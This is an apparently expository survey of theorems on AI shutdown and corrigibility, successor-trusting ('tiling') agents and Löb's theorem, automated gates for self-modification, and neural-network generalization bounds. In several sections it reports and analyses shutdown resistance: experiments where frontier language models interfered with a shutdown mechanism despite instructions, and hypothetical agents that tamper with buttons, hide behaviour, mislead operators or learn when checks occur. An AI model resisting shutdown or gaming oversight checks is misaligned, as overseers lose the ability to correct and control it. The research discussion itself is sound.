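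The proof compares total discounted rewards. The agent avoids shutdown whenever continuing has a positive value. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10, while tampering that gives a reward of 2.1 per step is worth 21. If a large enough reward can be reached only through a catastrophic state, the agent goes through that state.

Much of the result depends on the tampering action, which Nayebi defines as more rewarding than any other available action. The result therefore applies to a real system only if the system can alter its own reward and plans to maximize it. Turner disputes that trained networks plan to maximize reward.

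Nayebi also gives a possibility result. His assistant can ask for approval, act without it or switch itself off, and its score has five components. The weights below are one choice that meets his conditions, if the caution score can only be 0 or −1.

| Component | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for asking and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 44 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch remains as usable as before, less if not | 30 |
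| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Caution | 0 if there are no side effects, −1 if there are | 21 |
| Task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

Suppose the assistant acts without approval. Asking instead would raise the deference score by 2, which adds 88 to the total. Losses in truthfulness (44), caution (21) and the task score (20) could lower the total by at most 85. Switch access cannot fall, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. Asking is therefore always better. Similar comparisons show that the best policy is also truthful and cautious.

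The deference result nearly restates its assumption, since the largest component directly rewards the assistant for waiting. The theorem also guarantees that no combination of other incentives outweighs this reward. The weighted sum of the components is a single number, although Nayebi contrasts the design with a single reward. If an action could fix every later total at more than twice the normal maximum, a patient enough assistant would take it. The possibility result doesn't conflict with the impossibility result because the environments it covers contain no such action.

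A trained system would have to learn these components, and Nayebi bounds the effect of errors. Suppose the learned total is never wrong by more than m and the assistant's policy falls short of the best one by at most c. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes side effects is then at most C × (c + 4m), where C depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is 5/3. An error of 0.15 is small for a total that can reach 76, but it raises the bound to 1 even if c is 0, and a bound of 1 rules nothing out. Wider gaps between the weights help, but they also magnify errors in the heavily weighted components. The bound uses the largest error in any possible history, but tests measure errors only in the histories that somebody tries.

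Patient agents are a problem here too, because over many steps each safety margin has to exceed everything that later steps could contribute. Nayebi notes that increasing the deference weight can achieve this only if the discount factor is below 1/2, which means a reward three steps away counts for less than an eighth of its value. For more patient agents, he suggests capping rewards. He also shows that corrigibility does not guarantee good results. In one example, a perfectly deferential assistant asks an overseer who approves everything, and every outcome is bad.

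Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict ranking instead of large weights. In their design, the human's preferences depend on her instruction, and when she says "shut down", no amount of success at the task can make up for evading shutdown. This removes the need to choose weights, but it can make an agent extremely cautious. An agent that always puts obedience first should give up any task to lower its risk of disobeying by one in a billion.

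### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's own solution is to give up Completeness. An agent can then have a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If one option improves slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer it, but an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Many people have such a gap between two very different careers, so a small pay rise in one doesn't settle the choice.

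He proposes requiring that an agent have preferences only between runs of the same length. Between two long runs, the fact-finding agent would still prefer one with 5 facts to one with 4, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one. All 36 pairs could then be gaps, which Theorem 2 rules out for agents with complete preferences. The sacrifice in Theorem 3 also disappears, because it involves comparing a run that stops early with a longer one.

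Violating a condition only takes an agent outside the theorems. It doesn't prove that the agent will leave its button alone, since an agent with no preference could choose either option. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others (2026) therefore trained agents to choose randomly between lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes their experiments in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can prolong the game by moving onto a button. They scored each agent on two measures:

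- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split about 0.47.
- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. But an agent that picks the game's length evenly at random still prolongs it half the time, so the experiment tests whether agents lack a preference about length, not whether they leave the button alone. The hope is that an agent with no preference for a longer game has no reason to sacrifice anything for one.

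Thorstad argues that agents lose a lot by being safe in this way. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent prolongs the game and collects 100 coins, while a neutral agent averages 50.5. Both get the maximum Usefulness score, because that measure takes the game's length as given. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

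A defender can answer that the loss arises only when the agent controls how long it runs. If people set the running time, a neutral agent can do as well as any other in that time. But many ordinary actions, such as recharging a battery or fixing a fault that would crash a program, also affect how long a machine runs. A developer would have to distinguish these actions from interference with shutdown, or the agent might choose at random whether to recharge.

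### Testing the conditions on a language model

Researchers could test each condition by looking for patterns in a language model's choices. The last column gives rough expectations, not measurements.

| Condition | Test | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Offer the same two options with and without a third. | Doubtful, because wording and context easily change a model's answers |
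| Backward Induction | Change what happens a step after the choice and see whether the choice changes. | Probably, in models that write out plans |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Offer two routes to the same result, one of which involves tampering. | Probably not in familiar cases, if training discouraged tampering |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Find two outcomes the model treats as equal and move probability between them. | Unclear, because random answers can look like indifference |
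| Transitivity | Compare several outcomes in pairs and look for cycles. | Probably for clear choices, less so for close ones |
| Better Chances | Offer gambles between two outcomes that the model has already ranked. | Probably, when the prompt states the probabilities |
| Completeness | Improve one of two options slightly and see whether the model still wavers. | Open |
| Patience (Theorem 3) | Offer a smaller result now or a larger one later. | Probably, in agents trained on long tasks |

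The theorems also require the agent to have a preference about the button. In one prompt from *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, whose length the researchers describe on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that picks 3 when the length is 0 and switches to 2 as it increases is behaving as if it preferred to avoid shutdown. Since the choice has no real consequences, it may reflect what would be a suitable answer to the prompt rather than what the model would do with a real button.

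A theorem applies only if all its conditions hold at the same time, in the situation where the agent can reach the button. A model might rank outcomes consistently under one prompt and not under another, so a good result on a questionnaire does not show that the conditions hold in that situation. Theorem 1 also assumes that an agent never takes an option it ranks lower than another available one, but language models usually choose their words partly at random.

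### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad accepts Theorem 1 but argues that it concerns agents that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who prefers to eat the disgusting things he picks up on walks. When Thorstad tells him to drop something, the dog's preference changes and he drops it.

Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request is evidence that carrying on could be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the danger may come to prefer shutdown, much as in the off-switch game. The agent may also mind disobeying. If it does, it would not be indifferent to tampering after a request, and one of the six conditions would fail.

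This is a good answer to anyone who takes Theorem 1 to show that agents will ignore requests, but it is less convincing about what an agent does before a request arrives. An agent that would comply with a request, but would currently rather carry on, has a reason to prevent the request if it can predict its own compliance. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem also forbids agents to prevent requests, so he needs an agent that respects people's wishes before they express them.

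Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could confirm that the dislike was general enough. An agent might learn not to block the operator's way to the button but still hide its behaviour, persuade the operator with misleading arguments or build a decoy button. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when the opportunity was unusually large. Thorstad replies that such specific training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and resist people who ask it to stop. He thinks that imperfect alignment is a long way from that, and gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him.

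Their disagreement is partly about what the button is for. Thorstad considers only cases in which the agent's continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he does not object to an agent causing its own shutdown in those cases. But by then the agent's goals have already gone badly wrong, and whatever caused that may also have weakened its respect for requests. His argument is strong if training makes obedience more robust than an agent's other values. The theorems can't show whether it does, because they take the agent's preferences as given.

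### Experiments on shutdown resistance

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. In a 2025 follow-up to this line of work, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions. Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in their tests.

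Both teams doubt that the models valued survival for its own sake. According to ScienceAlert, the engineers who ran the original experiments suspect a drive to complete the task. That fits Theorem 1, which requires only a preference for continuing to run, for any reason. But a model could also show such a drive because it gives one instruction priority over another or repeats a habit from training, and neither kind of model needs to meet the six conditions. The experiments measured interference and did not test those conditions individually.

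The compliant runs do not refute the theorems either, because a proved theorem has no counterexamples. A model that leaves its shutdown button alone must lack the relevant preference, fail to meet one of the theorem's conditions, or be in a situation the theorem does not cover. Clearer instructions might have changed what the model preferred or made it unwilling to tamper with the button.

To find out whether Theorem 1 is relevant, researchers would have to measure whether a model prefers stopping or continuing, then check whether it treats the button accordingly across many tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning any sequence of an agent's actions into a shutdown evaluation, which could provide a variety of tasks for this test. Theorem 1 implies that a model that met its conditions would try to get the button pressed in tasks where it prefers to stop.

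## Theorems about agents that trust their successors

The shutdown theorems concern one agent whose preferences stay fixed. An AI system that writes software might also rewrite itself or build a replacement, and the new system might lack the safety properties that developers checked in the original. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares an agent that builds a successor to an employer. The agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor may be far more intelligent than the agent.

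In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of this problem, asking whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that reasons the same way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, calls agents that approve the construction of very similar agents "tiling" agents, because the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalize such an agent fails because of a theorem about what a proof system can prove about itself.

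### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust, the suggester. The agent makes each choice as follows:

1. The suggester proposes an action, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default action's. The proof must be in a fixed proof system T, such as standard set theory.
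2. The agent checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.

An outside observer can argue that this agent never expects to do worse than its default, because it either takes the default or has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. The argument relies on the premise that whatever T proves is true.

Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new version of the same design, which also uses T. The agent needs a proof in T that the new version will choose well. It can't work out all of the new version's choices in advance, because then it would already be as capable as the new version. It therefore has to use the observer's argument, which requires T to prove that whatever T proves is true.

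An agent can check a successor's proof once it has seen it, but *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. One remedy is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which allows the first agent to check each proof but reduces the successor to an assistant.

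### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The statement □φ → φ then means that if T proves φ, φ is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is that T can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ itself. The theorem applies to systems that can reason about their own proofs in three ways:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **Distribution:** T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
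- **Introspection:** T proves □A → □□A.

The proof also uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Kurt Gödel's methods give a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Let φ be "deleting the backups is safe", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the construction of ψ, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. By necessitation and distribution, T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), and therefore □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
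3. By introspection, T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → □φ.
4. By supposition, T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. That last statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. By necessitation, T proves □ψ.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give φ.

The derivation uses no facts about backups, so it works for any statement φ. An agent with full self-trust would accept □φ → φ for every φ, including "0 = 1", and could then prove anything, including that every plan is safe. If T is consistent, the agent cannot have full self-trust, and the argument for approving its successor fails, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

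In *Löb's Theorem*, a 2016 paper listed in Gross's *Drafts*, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein formalized several versions of the theorem in Agda, a proof checker, so its derivation is not in doubt. They treat proofs as programs, and in that setting the theorem implies that certain languages whose programs always finish cannot have an interpreter written in the same language. They also verified that their formalizations are consistent if Agda is. They needed an assumption of this kind because a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

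### Successors that use weaker systems

The simplest fix is to let each agent trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be standard set theory. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and can't approve another by this method.

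Developers could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, so the limit on the number of rewrites may not matter much in practice. More strangely, each new version must use a weaker proof system than the last, although it is supposed to be an improvement. Even a successor that is otherwise an exact copy must use a proof system one level lower.

For some goals, Fallenstein found a better arrangement, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only truths. Each system trusts the next one only about statements of the form "for every time t, this holds", where a program can check each case. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t" is an example if a program can simulate the environment. An agent can use this sequence to justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to discounted rewards, provided that a program can compute the rewards and discount factors. The extension works because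 rewards after some finite time add too little to matter.

The obstacle also affects an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. This program may rewrite any part of its code once it proves that the change raises its expected utility. It can't prove that a new machine with the same proof system is sound. Fallenstein and Soares found that it also struggles to prove that a change is better than no change. If its proof system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept any policy, including the best one by luck. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the change is strictly better.

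### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it eventually. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version of the agent reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

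The paradox arises when an agent treats the next version's proof as a guarantee. An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button at once, because it can't prove that the next version's proofs are sound and so can't justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the paradox, and warn that a repair must not bring the paradox back. Fallenstein's infinite sequence avoids the paradox because its restriction on statements excludes "Someone eventually presses the button", which no finite wait could show to be false.

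A commenter in the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the reasoning is a recursion with no base case. If there are only 100 steps, the agent at step 100 has no successor to leave the button to, so it presses the button, and all the earlier agents were right to expect that. Impatience also helps prevent procrastination. If each step of delay reduces the value of a press by 10 per cent, waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing now is worth 1, so a system that proves only true statements will not prove that waiting is just as good.

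Real projects have deadlines, so the paradox is a poor prediction of what an AI system will do. It is more useful as a test of rules for self-trust, because a rule that allows endless delay here also allows false conclusions. But a deadline doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because a system that accepts □φ → φ for every φ is inconsistent even if the agent has only one step left.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

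Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried replacing proofs with probabilities in 2013. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. Its information about those probabilities can be as precise as one likes, but never exact. This matters for a sentence G that is true if and only if the system gives G a probability below 0.5. If the system could determine that the probability was below 0.5, it could conclude that G was true and should raise the probability to 1. If it could determine that the probability was 0.5 or more, G would be false and the probability should be 0. With approximate information, the system can give G a probability of 0.5 without being able to determine whether that probability is below 0.5.

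No computer could run this system, because it gives probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and no program can separate the two groups. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it is also subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as proof-based agents are.

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents a method that a computer can, in principle, carry out. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. For example, it might assign a 10 per cent probability to a distant digit of π being 7 until it has time to calculate the digit. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

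A logical inductor assigns a statement a probability of roughly 95 per cent or more, conditional on later assigning it more than 95 per cent, even if it now finds the statement improbable. This is weaker than the principle that Löb's theorem rules out, because the inductor expects its later beliefs to be reliable without assuming that they are all true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the method, explains that this self-trust also depends on limited precision. Conditional on its future probability for G being exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns G a very low probability, because G is then false. If the condition is only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns G about 0.5.

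The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited computing time, with no bound on how long the inductor's trust takes to become accurate. It also covers only the same program after more computation. Approving a different program and its future actions is a further problem. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Tiling Agents*, includes "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" (2018).

### Löb's theorem with limited computation

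Limiting computation is not enough to avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The theorem allows proofs of any length, whereas real computers have limited time and memory, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for proofs of limited length. It concerns a series of statements φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on, each with its own limit on proof length. Suppose T proves that, from some point on, each statement is true if it has a proof within its limit. If the limits grow fast enough, T also proves all the statements from some point on.

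Critch uses this result to prove that certain programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. Their code ensures that if such proofs exist, both programs cooperate. The bounded theorem turns this conditional into a proof that they do cooperate, so they don't wait for each other forever.

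Earlier schemes had a program cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, so changing a single comment in the code could end the cooperation. Critch's programs can cooperate even when their code is written differently. Löb's theorem helps here because the programs act on the proofs they find, which makes the statement about cooperation true. The backups example is different because finding a proof that deletion is safe does not make it safe.

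The programs still need enough time to search for a proof, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length. It must also be possible to prove useful facts about the programs' behaviour from their code. One neural network could read another's parameters, but researchers have no general way to use those parameters to prove what a large network will do.

### The dispute over proof-based agents

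No proof system governs a trained network's choices. A language model can write a proof, but it does not have to find one before it acts. It can also accept "A" and "if A then B" and then deny B, which breaks the distribution rule. If it accepts a contradiction, it doesn't then accept every other statement. It could answer that it trusts an exact copy of itself without any of the consequences that Löb's theorem has for a proof system.

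*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics, so the paper concludes that these models are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem. This is good evidence that the obstacle is not peculiar to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's design, but it doesn't show that the result applies to trained networks, which need not follow any of these logics.

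*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI had recently succeeded by replacing logic-based systems with statistical learning, and that objection has become stronger since. The same work calls logical certainty an illusion, because even an agent that acts on proofs must assume some probability distribution over the environments it might be in.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. One of their two reasons for starting with it anyway is that it suits reasoning about source code, and they expect a self-improving AI to use something like formal logic when it needs very high confidence in a future version's code. This is plausible for ordinary software, but a trained network's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, not its source code.

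Their other reason is that similar problems probably arise without proofs. The evidence is that the procrastination paradox reappeared in the probabilistic system of 2013, so replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove every problem of self-reference. However, that system was another mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and nobody has shown that a trained network makes the same mistake.

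A more modest defence is that studying idealized agents reveals gaps in our concepts. In a discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one participant admits it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem helps anyone build a safe AI. The participant still values the problem because it is precise enough for researchers to check whether a proposed solution works, which is harder with purely verbal arguments. The results show that "trust a successor that reasons as you do" can mean several things. An agent might check each of the successor's proofs, accept all of its proofs in advance, accept only those about certain statements, or expect its probabilities to be reliable. Löb's theorem rules out only the second. That is useful to someone designing a system, but it gives no estimate of how a trained network would treat its successor.

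### Tiling without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility instead of relying on proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version given the chance.

Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They assume fairness, which here means that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same expected utility as some policy without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. For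 example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that settles every choice in one calculation never has to trust its later reasoning. In another version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green. When q is above 2/3 it presses red, although green both times would pay twice as much as red both times, so it could gain by modifying itself.

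The theorem for this version assumes that no such coordination failures occur. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is close to what they wanted to prove. They then propose narrower assumptions, one of which is roughly that leaving a later choice to whatever the best joint plan turns out to be is at least as good as fixing that choice now. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows this assumption to be wrong by a small amount ε. The error does not grow, so an agent that errs by 0.1 can value self-modification at most 0.1 more than leaving itself unchanged. According to the note, this does not guarantee tiling.

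These agents don't have to find proofs, but the other assumptions are still hard to meet. Self-modification has to work with certainty, and under the narrower assumptions it changes the agent's response to exactly one observation. Training a successor network changes huge numbers of parameters at once, and nobody can fully predict the results. The fairness assumption also fails if developers read an AI system's reasoning and retrain the system because of how it thinks. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice.

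### Automated checks on self-modification

An AI system can also change itself without trusting its own proof system if an outside program checks each change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that lets the programs it runs change its rules. Each change must come with a Lean proof that existing programs will keep their meaning. One accepted change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

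A language model could propose both the change and the proof, and people would need to trust only Lean's kernel. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof is about one change and the system never has to prove that the kernel is sound. An interpreter has exact rules, which give "keep their meaning" a precise definition, but developers have no comparable definition of what makes a new network at least as safe as the old one.

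*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates, which are programs that accept or reject proposed updates. A gate could be a test suite, a reward model or an AI reviewer. The paper proves, with a Lean formalization, that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. In the proof, the current program scores 0, and a program scores 1 only if it eventually outputs 1. The proposed update runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts an update that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

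A gate that requires proofs can block bad updates, but it also blocks infinitely many good ones. Proving that an update is better may require proving that the old program never halts, and no proof system can prove every such fact. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a classical theorem from 1953.

The assumption about the gate fits real systems much better than the assumption that an agent acts only on proofs, since test suites and reward models are programs that return an answer. But the theorem rules out only a gate that is right about every possible program, and few developers expect to have one. A useful gate can still exist for the updates they receive.

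Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can meet a perfect standard if it measures only what a program achieves within a fixed time and considers a limited number of updates. It can simply run them all. The self-referential update no longer causes trouble, because running the gate takes longer than the time limit. The remaining risk is that the timed score differs from the true one. In this example, with six tasks, the gate accepts three updates in a row:

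| Program | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate doesn't detect the damage, because the original program was too slow on the broken task to get credit for it. This failure requires no self-reference or deception. Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system that proposes updates learns when those longer tests happen.

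## Generalization bounds and infinite-width limits for neural networks

The gate in the last example failed because it measured a different score from the one that mattered. Developers who train a network have a similar problem, because they can count its mistakes on the training examples but want to know how often it will be wrong on new ones. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how these two error rates relate, and researchers have compared its theorems with trained networks more often than those of any other field.

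A network's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it makes a mistake on a new example from the same source. Developers estimate the test error with examples they kept out of training. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far the test error can exceed the training error.

### The simplest bound

Suppose a developer writes down, before seeing any data, a finite list H of all the networks that training could produce. Training then uses n examples that come independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list satisfies:

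test error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here |H| is the number of networks on the list, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the risk that the examples happen to be misleading. The proof has three steps:

1. Take one network chosen without looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its training error is more than t below its test error is at most e^(−2nt²).
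2. Training chooses a network after looking at the data, so it may choose one that was merely lucky on those examples. The probability that any network on the list was that lucky is at most |H| × e^(−2nt²).
3. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the added term.

The proof uses no facts about how training works, so the bound would hold even for a procedure that searched for the network whose training error most understates its true error. This makes the bound very general but also pessimistic.

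An image classifier with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible parameter settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the added term is about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The developer would need more than 11 million examples just to bring the added term down to 1.

Suppose the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits. It then belongs to a list of only 2^10,000 networks, and with δ = 0.05 the added term is about 0.26. If the training error is 2 per cent, the test error is at most 28 per cent. This bound is informative for a task with ten categories, where random guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The developer must fix the compression scheme before seeing the data. Otherwise the developer could choose a scheme that encodes the trained network as "1" and claim that it compresses to one bit.

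*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a more flexible version of the bound. Each network h has a weight P(h) fixed in advance, the weights add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. Networks with short descriptions can have large weights, which makes their penalties small. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to networks whose parameters are partly random.

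The weights matter even when someone only chooses the wording of a prompt. For prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln|H| is about 216. With 100 examples, the added term is 1.05, which makes the bound vacuous. If the weights favoured ordinary English enough to reduce 216 to 60, the term would fall to 0.56. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) develops bounds with more informative weights for such cases.

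### Networks that fit random labels

Older bounds measure the capacity of a whole class of functions. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the best function in the class can match random signs (+1 or −1) assigned to the training examples. If the class contains a matching function for every pattern of signs, a good fit to the training data is no evidence of a good fit to new data.

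Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They took CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. Standard networks still reached zero training error, but their test error was about 90 per cent because the labels had no relation to the photographs. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training data but did far better on new photographs.

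A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error has the same value in both runs. The run with random labels had a test error of 90 per cent, so the bound must be at least that high for both. A useful bound therefore has to depend on something that differs between the runs, such as the particular network that training found.

A network's compressed size is one candidate measure of complexity for a generalization bound. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. The simplest bound then adds about 1.07 to the training error rate. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous, which is correct for random labels. A network trained on the true labels may compress much further because those labels follow patterns.

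### The first informative bounds and a limit on the method

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed informative error bounds for small networks with many more parameters than training examples. The networks sorted handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They added as much random noise to the parameters as the network could tolerate. A parameter that works anywhere within a wide range can be described in few bits, which gives a tighter bound. The bounds were about 16 to 22 per cent, while the measured test error was about 3 per cent and guessing would give 50 per cent. These bounds apply to the noisy network, not to the original.

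Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found a limit to this approach in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019). Uniform convergence means that training and test error are close for every network in a set at once, as in step 2 of the proof above. Even when they restricted the set to networks that training produces from typical data, they found tasks where any uniform convergence bound is almost vacuous although the networks generalize well.

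In one task, a network learns to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, and its test error is low. Moving every training point to the other sphere and changing its label accordingly gives a new sample that is as typical as the original, but the trained network's error on it is close to 100 per cent. A bound that covers all typical samples has to allow for the gap between that error and the low test error.

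Nagarajan and Kolter built these tasks to prove the result, so it does not rule out useful bounds for other tasks. But they also found that several published bounds grew as they added training data, while the measured test error fell, so those bounds did not measure what made the networks generalize.

### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats for natural logarithms or bits for base 2. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11 nats, or 15.6 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous.

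Tokens in a document depend on one another, which violates the assumption that examples are independent. Counting each document as one example avoids this, but Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for language models by compressing the models to less than a hundredth of their size. According to Finzi and colleagues, this much compression severely degrades a model's performance.

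Later that year Lotfi and colleagues bounded the average loss over new draws of each training token, with the text before it held fixed. This lets every token count as a data point. Finzi and colleagues improved this bound. Theirs depends mainly on the complexity C, which is the model's compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Its largest term grows with C instead of √C, which makes the bound tighter because C is small (if C is 1/9, for example, √C is 1/3).

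They work through a typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter after compression:

| Reason for the added loss | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Size of the compressed model | 1.22 |
| Smoothing, which mixes in some even guessing so that no loss is unlimited | 0.47 |
| Accuracy lost through compression | 0.10 |
| Variation in loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

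The training loss in this case is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing evenly among about 45. The bound is loose, but much better than the loss from choosing evenly among 50,000 tokens.

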